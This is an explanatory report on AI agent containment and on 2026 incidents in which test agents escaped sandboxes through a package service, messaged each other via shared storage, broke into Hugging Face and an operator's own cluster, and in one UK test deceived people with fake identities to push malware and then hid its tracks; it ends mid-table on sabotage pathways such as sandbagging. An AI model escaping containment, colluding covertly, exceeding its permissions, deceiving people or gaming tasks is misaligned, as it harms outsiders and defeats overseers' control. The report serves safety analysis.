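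Cutting the internet link leaves three components within the agent's reach, and cutting the build link as well leaves one. The build link affects the count more because removing it cuts off both the build system and the secrets store behind it. Neither cut changes the agent's own settings. RAND's controls for internal systems include restricting a language model's access to internal services, which RAND justifies as a defence against insider threats. That control would change the count here only if the company removed access to the package service altogether, because that is the agent's only connection. The cuts in the table come under a separate RAND control, network segmentation, which limits the traffic between services.

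The count leaves out how hard each step would be. A well-maintained package service counts the same as one that still has its factory password, though a misaligned agent might never get past the well-maintained one. The count also leaves out detection. An attempt on the secrets store could set off an alarm within seconds, while unusual traffic to the internet might go unnoticed for weeks. The worst-case assumption also allows for only full access or none, but partial access is common. In the compiler incident, for example, the model read some files without taking over the machine.

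Each component adds one to the count, but the components aren't equally important. "The internet" is billions of machines. The secrets store may matter even more than its position suggests, since its keys could open systems that aren't in the example. One service can also affect another without opening a connection to it. If the build system still collects packages from the package service, a bad package could reach the build system even after the company has stopped the package service from opening connections. So the count is best for comparing two configurations of the same system. It is a poor measure of risk and a poor way to compare one company's coding agent with another's.

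### Access and the tendency to use it

The count is the same whichever model the agent runs. To test how its models behave, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. It reported the test in November 2026. Pogorelec gives the rates as 3.1% of scenarios for Claude Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

If the weakened sandbox gave each model much the same openings, most of the difference between 39% and 3.1% must come from the models. Lack of skill is unlikely to explain Mythos 5.2's lower rate, because Anthropic describes it as its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. It seems the model could have used the openings but mostly left them alone.

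Other models have improved too, however. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 was less prone to escape in controlled tests. This is true compared with Mythos 5, but Opus 5.5, released in September, was only 0.2 percentage points behind. Mythos 5.1 had already done much better than Mythos 5 in a different Anthropic audit, where it tried to escape sandboxes about as often as Opus 5.

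An operator can reduce this kind of incident by changing the model or by removing exposed credentials. Suppose a company gives its agent 10,000 tasks, and in 100 of them somebody has left a credential within reach that the agent shouldn't use. At the rates in Anthropic's test, Mythos 5 would use the credential in about 39 tasks and Mythos 5.2 in about three. If the company kept Mythos 5 but removed 90 of the 100 credentials, the number would fall to about four, nearly as large a reduction as changing the model. Doing both would bring the expected number down to about 0.3.

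This calculation assumes that the test's rate carries over to ordinary work, and there are reasons to doubt that. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 more often said it suspected a test than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a related figure from the model's system card. In 43% of the transcripts from a separate audit, readings of the model's internal state suggested that it recognised a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the card includes almost no information about the direction or size of this awareness's effect on behaviour.

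The 3.1% rate could be too low or too high as an estimate of behavior in real work. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, which would make the figure too low. But a model may also conclude that nothing around it is real and that breaking out would therefore harm nobody, which could make its rate higher in a test than in real work. Anthropic now measures this second pattern in its audits and found that Mythos 5 took dangerous actions in such scenarios significantly more often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1.

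There may not be a single tendency to measure. Anthropic's classifier for clear-cut misuse of credentials never flagged Mythos 5.1 in a fixed set of older training environments, but it flagged 0.43% of episodes over all of the model's training. When Anthropic gave the model a login screen but no password, it tried to guess one every time, as did all the other Claude models in the test. In about 20% of those runs, Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious ways to get past the login screen.

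Unlike in most tasks, the model at the login screen couldn't do what it had been asked to do with the access it had. Anthropic reports the same pattern in sandboxes, where models tried to reach outside when a task was impossible from within, though none succeeded during that audit. This complicates least privilege a little, because removing access that a task needs may push an agent to look for a substitute. An operator who tightens an agent's permissions should therefore check that the agent can still finish its work, or that it has an easy way to stop and ask.

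## Sandboxes, networks and shared services

Operators usually build a sandbox from several nested barriers. The innermost is often a container, which gives a program its own view of the files and running processes on a machine. Containers start quickly and use little memory because they all share the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. The shared kernel is also their main weakness, because a program that takes control of it can escape its container and get into every other container on the machine.

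A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. It runs on a physical computer, called the host, which can run many virtual machines and keep them separate. If an operator puts the container inside a virtual machine, a program that breaks out of the container controls only the virtual machine. To reach the host, it must also break out of the virtual machine, which is usually harder.

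Network rules determine which addresses a machine can contact. They matter even when the other barriers hold, because code can do a lot of harm over an open connection without leaving its container. A program with root access (full control of a machine) can rewrite any firewall inside that machine, so operators should enforce the rules outside it, such as at a gateway that all traffic has to pass through.

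Sandboxed code depends on services that cross these barriers. A coding agent has to install packages, but letting every sandbox fetch them from the internet would defeat the network rules. Many companies therefore run a package mirror or cache, an internal server that hands out copies, so that each sandbox needs only one connection. The server has to answer requests from inside the sandboxes, and if it fetches packages on demand, it also needs its own connection to the internet. It tends to serve many sandboxes at once, so it spans the boundaries between sandboxes as well as the boundary between them and the internet.

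A sandbox that can contact only the package server can thus reach anything on the internet that the server will fetch for it. The network rules may work perfectly and still not prevent this, because the server makes the outgoing request and has permission to do so. Security engineers call a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf a "confused deputy". A company can avoid the problem by copying packages in advance and giving the server no outside connection, though it must then store far more packages and keep them up to date. Rapid7, a security company, counts package mirrors, build systems and test infrastructure as part of the security boundary whenever they stand between a capable agent and the internet.

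### The package service at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet through a package service and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives the fullest account. Most of the agents involved were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work, so containment depended heavily on the sandbox.

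Each run had its own container, with a command line, a browser and a way to install packages. OpenAI controlled the network separately, and the settings varied. Some runs nominally had no internet access, while others could read web pages through a central cache that restricted what they could reach. The containers got packages from a copy of JFrog's Artifactory that OpenAI hosted internally. OpenAI intended this to limit outside access and make installation more reliable.

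This is much like the software company's setup for its coding agent, and it had similar weaknesses. The package service had its own internet connection so that it could download packages. By design, many runs logged in to it with the same credential, which made it hard to trace a single run or cut it off.

In late May, agents found a flaw that let them send requests to the internet through the package service. A month later, a different flaw let agents use the shared credential to obtain an administrator's credential. Any run that held the shared credential therefore needed only one flaw to take control of the whole service, though OpenAI might until then have thought the credential was useful only for installing packages.

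OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had crashed it, and soon launched a rebuilt version. The company removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the path that had led to administrator access. But the rebuilt service was still connected to the internet, and by 8 July agents had used another flaw to get back online.

The next day, an agent got root access to the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to contact the internet directly. OpenAI's network rules blocked the connection, as intended. The agent then escaped through the package service, which the rules allowed it to use.

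OpenAI emphasises that several of these flaws were previously unknown, so nobody could have patched them beforehand. This is a fair defence of its patching but not of the design. By OpenAI's own account, agents used at least four flaws in the package service between May and July. Each repair removed one route but left the service connected to both the sandboxes and the internet, so the next flaw was just as useful.

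### How shared storage became a message board

OpenAI intended most of its agents to work alone, but two runs can communicate through any storage that one can write to and the other can read. They can do this without exploiting a flaw or having a network connection between their sandboxes.

The channel at OpenAI began more or less by accident. On 8 May, an agent in training needed online files for a spreadsheet task but couldn't reach them. It tried to get them through the package service and failed, but happened to leave a file there. Four days later, an agent that was missing a protein database guessed that another agent might have it and left a note on the package service asking for it. Other agents found notes like this one the next day and started writing their own. OpenAI says they did all of this with the shared credential, without exploiting any vulnerability.

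These agents' permissions showed only that they could use the package service, but this access also let them leave messages for strangers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the incident with Redwood Research. According to their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the product isn't explicitly designed to keep its users' activity apart. Even before the agents began writing to each other on purpose, they could see traces of the packages that others were installing.

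A channel like this matters for security because one run can use what another finds. Suppose each of 1,000 runs has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. If the runs are isolated, an operator should expect about one escape. There is a 63% chance that at least one run finds a way out, and if the runs share a message board, all of them can then use it. At OpenAI, agents used the board to share credentials, unfinished work and ways of reaching the internet.

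The July rebuild wiped the board, but agents had a new one by 8 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that an agent could create folders on the rebuilt service without logging in. Other agents could read the folders' names, so agents used the names as messages. Removing the shared credential therefore didn't stop them. To close the channel, OpenAI would have had to stop runs from writing anything that other runs could see, for example by giving each run its own copy of the cache or a read-only one. It did neither, partly because the people handling the outage didn't realise how significant the board was.

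Shared storage can also connect runs that take place at different times. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model in a separate test found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a part of the cache open to anyone. A signing key is the secret a service uses to mark credentials as genuine. The agents used it to create a new administrator credential, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. Deleting the old administrator accounts could not have prevented this, since anyone with the key could create new credentials.

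Runs can also come into contact outside the operator's network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in the same month, in which one agent left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub offering to collaborate. Later agents found and used accounts it had left. The institute ran the agents in virtual machines to isolate them from its other systems, and none of them tried to break out. But it had deliberately given them internet access, so they could all write to the same public website.

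### What the agents reached

Once online, OpenAI's agents searched Hugging Face for material related to their tests. On 10 July, one of them found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset, all with permission to write to the site, and posted them on the message board. The exposed credentials gave the agents a way into the site without a break-in. Even an organisation that confines its own agents carefully can't do much about credentials that strangers leave on the internet.

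The credentials gave the agents only ordinary users' access. They gained more by exploiting flaws in the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face. These servers have to open files uploaded by strangers, and they also held credentials for other parts of the company's systems, so an upload could affect much more than the server that opened it.

The table lists the main systems the agents got into, including some they used along the way.

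| System | Access reached | Reported limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package service | Administrator access, several times | OpenAI found no sign that other runs used software the agents had substituted in its cache |
| A customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform | Full control of the customer's container, which agents used to relay traffic | Modal says its own platform and isolation held |
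| A user's account at a storage company that OpenAI doesn't name | Storage for files and stolen credentials | OpenAI found no evidence of effects beyond that account |
| Hugging Face | 41 production servers, administrator-level access to a cluster, four private code repositories, and credentials for cloud, VPN and messaging services | Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets |
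| OpenAI's research cluster | Administrator access, and credentials for its secrets store, identity service and build platform | OpenAI reports no effect on customer data |

At Hugging Face, the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code on one server to having administrative access across several clusters (groups of machines that one system manages together). How far they got depended largely on what each stolen credential allowed. One agent took a server's temporary credential, but it covered only that server, and the cluster rejected the agent's wider requests. This shows that least privilege can work even after an attacker has taken over the machine. Another server's account could read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, and that secret gave much wider access.

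Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) supports the broad outline of OpenAI's account. Hugging Face published it on 16 July, before it knew which model was behind the attack or who was running it. By then, the company had traced the intruder from a dataset-processing server to the underlying machine, and from there into several internal clusters. OpenAI had no part in the disclosure, so the agreement between the two accounts is reassuring. Both companies also brought in outside security specialists, and OpenAI says its advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings.

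An incident in OpenAI's own cluster is the closest real example of the worst case for the software company's coding agent, in which control of one service leads to control of the next. On 19 July, agents got out of a container that ran the package service and took control of the machine hosting it. They then became administrators of the cluster and gained credentials for its secrets store and for the platform that builds OpenAI's software. They read 956 secrets, including credentials for a tool that OpenAI used to monitor security, so they could also reach part of the control scheme. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

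The software substitution in the table's first row could also have been serious. On 9 July, agents placed their own software in the cache under the name of a trusted test component. Any system that later requested the component could have received and run the agents' version, even though the agents had no connection to that system. OpenAI stores many things in the cache so that other systems can trust and reuse them, so untrusted code that can alter the cache has a way into every system that relies on it.

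### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, along with a copy of the main message board. METR reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, leaving more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on OpenAI's internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

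OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority used the board (6% if the total was 20,000). Most of the others may never have found it, so we can't conclude that they would have behaved better. Of the agents that did find it, about 58% joined the attack. Others refused, and OpenAI quotes one that called the break-in "clearly unethical". METR found that agents most often joined to learn how ExploitGym scored its tasks, so that they could cheat without losing marks.

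The numbers of agents and messages are probably the most reliable part of the investigation. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that the transcripts they had covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the main board. However, many transcripts had gaps, and agents exchanged some files elsewhere.

The findings about the agents' reasons are less certain. Most transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators analysed them with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR says Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, and made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. They saw no sign that it was lying, but weren't confident they would have caught it. They also had no access to the research model, so they couldn't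 change the conditions and see whether it behaved differently.

The agreement with OpenAI also restricted the investigation to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the message boards in May and the takeover of OpenAI's cluster on 19 July. The investigators had no mandate to assess OpenAI's safeguards or the extent of the break-in. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says it mentions every redaction important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

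As a result, the outside evidence is strongest on what the agents did during one week and how they worked together. Readers mostly have to rely on OpenAI's account of the configuration failures, the early history and the damage inside the company.

### Impossible tasks, long runs and rewarded shortcuts

OpenAI thinks that impossible tasks were an important cause of the incident. Beforehand, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

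Some of the 198 tasks may be possible. METR cites an estimate from ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs have no solution of the kind the test intended, but models may have found correct answers to some of these by another route.

Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to explore their sandbox and end up on the message board. OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, to measure the most its models could do. The research model had also been trained to persist, and rarely gave up. The effect of longer reasoning is hard to separate from the effect of impossible tasks, because an agent that can't solve its task tends to use more of the time available.

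Training had rewarded some of the behaviour. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original found a way to reach it, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs. The training included tasks with missing tools or broken connections, where a forbidden shortcut could be the only way to succeed. The login screens in Anthropic's training created the same problem.

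OpenAI suspects that training also taught agents to communicate through unofficial channels. It trains its models to work together through an approved collaboration tool. In rare cases when the tool was unavailable, they improvised other channels, and were sometimes rewarded for it. During the training run OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but the more serious kinds, such as passing data to other agents, became much more common.

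The prompt may have been another influence. *Emergent cyber behavior when AI agents become offensive threat actors*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, warns that agents can take phrases such as "this task is urgent" as encouragement to attack whatever is in their way. OpenAI didn't publish the specific prompt it used, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). But METR reports that the instructions clearly limited agents to one intended vulnerability, so vague rules don't explain much of what happened.

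### An outlier or a general danger

In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the incident to "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario", which it says required a rare combination of impossible tasks, long, persistent runs, and messages between agents that drew them away from their goals. Its best evidence is an evaluation it built afterwards, in which models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they attempted ExploitGym with the software and instructions that surround them in ChatGPT. OpenAI also never intended to release the research model that led the attack.

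Others see a more general problem. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls it a textbook example of an AI that pursues success at its task in ways its creators didn't intend. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that better infrastructure won't be enough as models become more capable, because the fault lies in how companies train them, and nobody knows how to fix that. Platformer quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, as saying that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She evidently didn't regard it as a fluke, though it isn't clear how anyone would measure progress towards a takeover.

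The UK institute's test is some evidence that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. Agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and an Anthropic model took most of those actions. Some of the conditions were the same, including disabled filters and tasks that agents wrongly believed had no legitimate solution. But in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation. The institute concludes that the incidents point to a "shift in the risk landscape", but cautions that it saw few events and can't say how common they would be elsewhere.

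Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks people have lumped together incidents that involved different failures, Scientific American reports. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, the UK institute had intentionally opened the internet connection, and Meta gave a model internet access through a testing error. A better sandbox might have stopped the first incident but would have done little about the other two.

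OpenAI's description fits the scale of the incident better than its causes. Hundreds of agents jointly attacking another company was unusual. But long runs are a selling point for AI agents, and OpenAI says it can't easily ensure that every task in large-scale training has a legitimate solution. Unofficial channels were rare, but they had appeared in training weeks before the attack. Software companies commonly use shared package services with internet access. OpenAI seems to accept part of this, since it also calls the incident a "warning shot" for the world.

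The hundredfold reduction is encouraging for OpenAI's customers, but it is less useful for tests that must run without the usual safeguards. It may also overstate how much safer a large deployment becomes. Suppose 1 in 10 unprotected runs would break into a shared service, and the product's safeguards reduce this to 1 in 1,000. Among 1,000 runs, at least one would probably still succeed, and one success may be enough if the runs can share what they find.

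## The open internet, other organisations and people

The operator of an agent with internet access can't fully list the agent's attack surface, because most of it belongs to other people. An engineer at the software company can check which passwords are on the coding agent's machine and remove some of them, but nobody at the company can do that for a stranger's server, which may have a weak password. The server's owner also never agreed to take part in a test.

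Harm can spread much further through public software registries. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, lets people open an account and upload code that other machines may install automatically. If the coding agent uploaded a harmful package, the agent could affect computers it had never contacted, and the company couldn't recall the package from them.

Accounts on public sites give an agent a name to act under and a place to leave things, and both remain after the operator shuts down the sandbox. An agent can misuse such a site without breaking into it. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI confirmed its agents had turned a little-known German wiki into a message board. An outside group, Nightingale Collective, had found about 18,000 of the agents' posts. OpenAI could wipe the message board on its own package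 service, but it did not own the wiki.

An agent with internet access can also write to people. A person can approve a change, open a file or hand over a password, and may have access that the agent lacks. The software company can train its own staff to expect suspicious messages, but it can't train everyone else its agent might contact.

### How test agents got online

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* classes both Anthropic's and Meta's incidents as accidental connections, using Ciaran Martin's distinction between escapes, accidental connections and intended ones. Meta's model went on to exploit a vulnerability at another company.

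If the connection is accidental, someone needs to check that the sandbox is closed, because strong isolation elsewhere doesn't help when a connection is left open. If it is intentional, as it was in the UK AI Security Institute's test, the operator has to decide which addresses the task requires and what the agent may do there. These differences matter much less to the organisation at the other end, because the agent reaches its systems uninvited in every case.

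### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its past tests and published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. In six, a model had broken into the systems of real organisations. Four of the six affected the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

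All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The testing company Irregular had built the environments. Anthropic's prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, and neither knew. The prompt set no limits on where the model could look for the data. Anthropic had switched off its usual filters against hacking, so the models' own judgement was almost the only safeguard once the isolation failed.

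Six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't measure the chance that a model with an open connection will attack someone, because the total presumably includes many runs in which the model never looked beyond its practice target. The search was also incomplete, since Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts it had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

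### What the models did when the targets looked real

Claude Opus 4.7 carried out the four runs against one company. When it couldn't find the data on its practice target, it searched further and found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it also deleted a user's account. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

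Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, expecting the fictional company in its exercise to install it. It spent hundreds of steps trying to open an account, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Early on, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then talked itself into believing that it was in a simulation. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware. One scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the database of the company that ran the scanner.

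The third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, lost its practice target when that machine shut down automatically. The model then tested whether the internet it could see was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and broke into an unrelated company's systems. It later recognised that the company was real, declared it out of bounds and stopped.

This was the newest of the three models, and in July Anthropic found its decision to stop somewhat encouraging. Anthropic then tested all three models by restarting them from saved points in the transcripts, sometimes after editing the evidence shown to them. The table gives Anthropic's main results.

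| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | Acted on the real company's site in about 69% of replays |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | About 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice from the site that access was not permitted | About 23%, almost all of it limited to reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | Hints that the internet was real | No significant change in its actions |
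| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays |
| Research model | None, from the point where it had stopped | Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of replays |
| Research model | A statement, inserted into its reasoning, that the target was real | Stopped in every replay |

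The research model's restraint seems to have been partly luck. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping every ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. But if its reasons for continuing carried over from one step to the next, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Opus 4.7's problem was instead that it assumed the company had somehow agreed to take part. It already accepted that the company was real, so further proof of that made little difference. Evidence that the company had not agreed was much more effective.

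### Operational failure or misalignment

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a test.) The company had told its models to hack and had misinformed them about the internet connection. The models kept working on their assigned tasks, and a properly sealed environment would have prevented the incidents. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute made a similar point to Scientific American about the summer's incidents: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks."

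This explains how the runs began better than it explains why they continued. Four of the original six runs were by Opus 4.7, which had worked out that the company was real, so a false belief that everything was simulated can't account for them. The model may have been honestly mistaken about permission, but it questioned who owned the site or had authorised the attack in its reasoning in only 1.5% of replays. When Anthropic asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had no permission.

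Mythos 5 is harder to judge because it kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the result of each action on its own, without the rest of the transcript, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly judged only about 1% that way. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. The gap probably overstates the bias, because the copies hadn't read the prompt that described a simulation, and anyone who had could reasonably demand stronger evidence.

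The replays count more heavily against the July view, because a mistaken belief can excuse an action only if correcting the belief would have changed the action. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to say so, but no less likely to continue. Only an unambiguous statement that it was real changed what the model did.

By September, Anthropic had withdrawn much of its earlier view. It now says it shouldn't have made strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said. It attributes the models' conduct to biased reasoning and recklessness. It still maintains that isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents.

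Training may partly explain this. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was blocked. It released the other version, partly because employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual degree of misalignment.

Anthropic's two explanations are compatible, because each incident required both an open connection and a model willing to use it against strangers. The fourth incident involved a further operational failure, a fault in the test software that stopped the model from quitting. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, and also broke into a third party's machine. In Anthropic's later experiments,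 the research model quit within four turns of losing its target in every replay where it had a working way to do so without penalty.

Anthropic has since asked outside testers to run cyber evaluations without internet access by default, verify the isolation before each evaluation, and confirm that the task has a solution. It also wants prompts to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement like "You do not have internet access" gives a model no guidance if it finds a connection.

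A clear instruction can become less effective during a long run. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but stopped in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier.

### The UK test with an open connection

AISI, the UK institute, opened the connection so that its agents could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker can do. Its 122 runs in July 2026 covered seven models on two practice networks. Ten of these runs included unsanctioned actions, 19 in total.

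Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. These occurred in nine of its 43 runs (21%), as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs. Models with GPT-5.6 Sol's 3% rate would have a better than one-in-four chance of completing 44 runs without an incident, so this result isn't strong evidence that the five were safer.

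Mythos 5's rate is high enough to stand out, although its nine runs may not be fully independent, since the accounts left on GitHub could make misconduct easier in a later run. The number of actions is an even less useful measure of how often the problem arises, because one agent took most of them in a single sustained effort.

The agents had permission to use the internet for their task. This also let them contact anyone online, which nobody had meant them to do. AISI hadn't told them not to deceive people, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. It had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. AISI now requires a positive reason for granting internet access and is building finer controls over what agents on its practice networks can reach.

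### Conduct towards people

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the maintainers, who decide which changes the project accepts, and created fake identities to pressure one of them into approving its code. It also sent people messages and files, some of them harmful, and planted instructions meant for other people's AI coding tools. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

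A student outside the institute challenged the proposed change. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies the student as Sinan Can Demir, 24, of the University of Texas at Dallas, who warned the maintainer that the change contained malware. The agent then tried to discredit Demir from a separate account. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

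Demir and the maintainer did much of the work that the institute's control scheme was meant to do, though they had no part in it. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. A test that relies on alert strangers shifts some of the responsibility for its safety onto people who don't know it is happening.

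Mitchell's point about hacking fits this behaviour less well. The institute had asked for an attack on a practice network, but the agent chose by itself to deceive people who had nothing to do with the exercise. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic's assessment found severe overreach and dishonesty. Apollo Research's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told Scientific American that similar behaviour in several companies' models suggests a stubborn problem, since the companies have enormous financial incentives to fix it.

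### Telling the model that its target is real

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, October 2026), a follow-up, replayed the scenario in simulation. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person unconnected with the test, an obvious precaution, did not lower the attack rate.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's PyPI replays, where a plain statement that the host was live stopped the original attack. The two experiments used different scenarios, and one message concerned a machine while the other concerned a person, which may explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that the model noticed the institute's replays were simulations and dismissed the message as part of the exercise.

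Disbelief is unlikely to fully explain the attacks. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. However, its answers don't reliably show what it believed. In Anthropic's study of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when promised that operators wouldn't read them, compared with 13% otherwise.

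In other replays, Mythos 5 did argue, with invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. Anthropic suggests that training may encourage this assumption. Many training environments are simulations, so a model may learn to conclude that it is in one whenever it is unsure. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says it thinks nothing is real. Their recommendation seems right, given that Mythos 5 gave the same excuse on the real internet.

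Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks.

The size of the improvement depends on which model is the baseline. When Anthropic simulated a capture-the-flag task that a model could solve only by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, but the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did so in only 21% and 22%. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact rates or ranking, because an automated tester was trying to draw out bad behaviour. The newer models caused severe harm only after saying that their surroundings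 were simulated. They were correct, but Mythos 5 had said the same about PyPI, which was real.

An operator can't assume that a newer model will treat outsiders better. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through other people's software more often than the company's previous models had.

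## The code, models and research an AI produces

An agent that never leaves its sandbox can still harm the people who use its work. The software company's coding agent can only propose changes to one repository, but once an engineer merges a change, customers run it on their own machines with whatever access the product has there. The agent's employer asks it for software every day, so it doesn't have to tamper with a shared cache to deliver its software to other systems, as OpenAI's agents did.

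People and programs rely on other kinds of work in the same way. Build settings determine which packages go into a finished product. Training data shapes the next model. A manager may decide that a system is safe to release because of a test result, or skip the test because of an agent's advice. The person or program that acts on the work often has far more access than the agent that produced it.

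The harm may also come long after the agent's session ends. A flaw that an engineer merges in March could cause damage in October, when the company may have already replaced the model. Stopping the agent wouldn't remove the flaw, so the main trust boundary is the point where somebody accepts the work, such as the review before a merge or the check on a dataset before training.

In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, AI agents covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Writing code and labelling transcripts are ordinary assignments for AI agents, but the simulations don't show how often agents act this way in real work.

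### The pathways in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published several lists of the ways its models could sabotage an organisation that relies on them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes nine pathways that are not catastrophes in themselves but could each contribute to one later. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) lists eight, and the *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) lists six.

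| Pathway | Access it presupposes | Ordinary check in the way | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, deliberately poor work on safety research ("sandbagging") | Routine research tasks, in large numbers | Researchers who review the work and notice its quality | All three |
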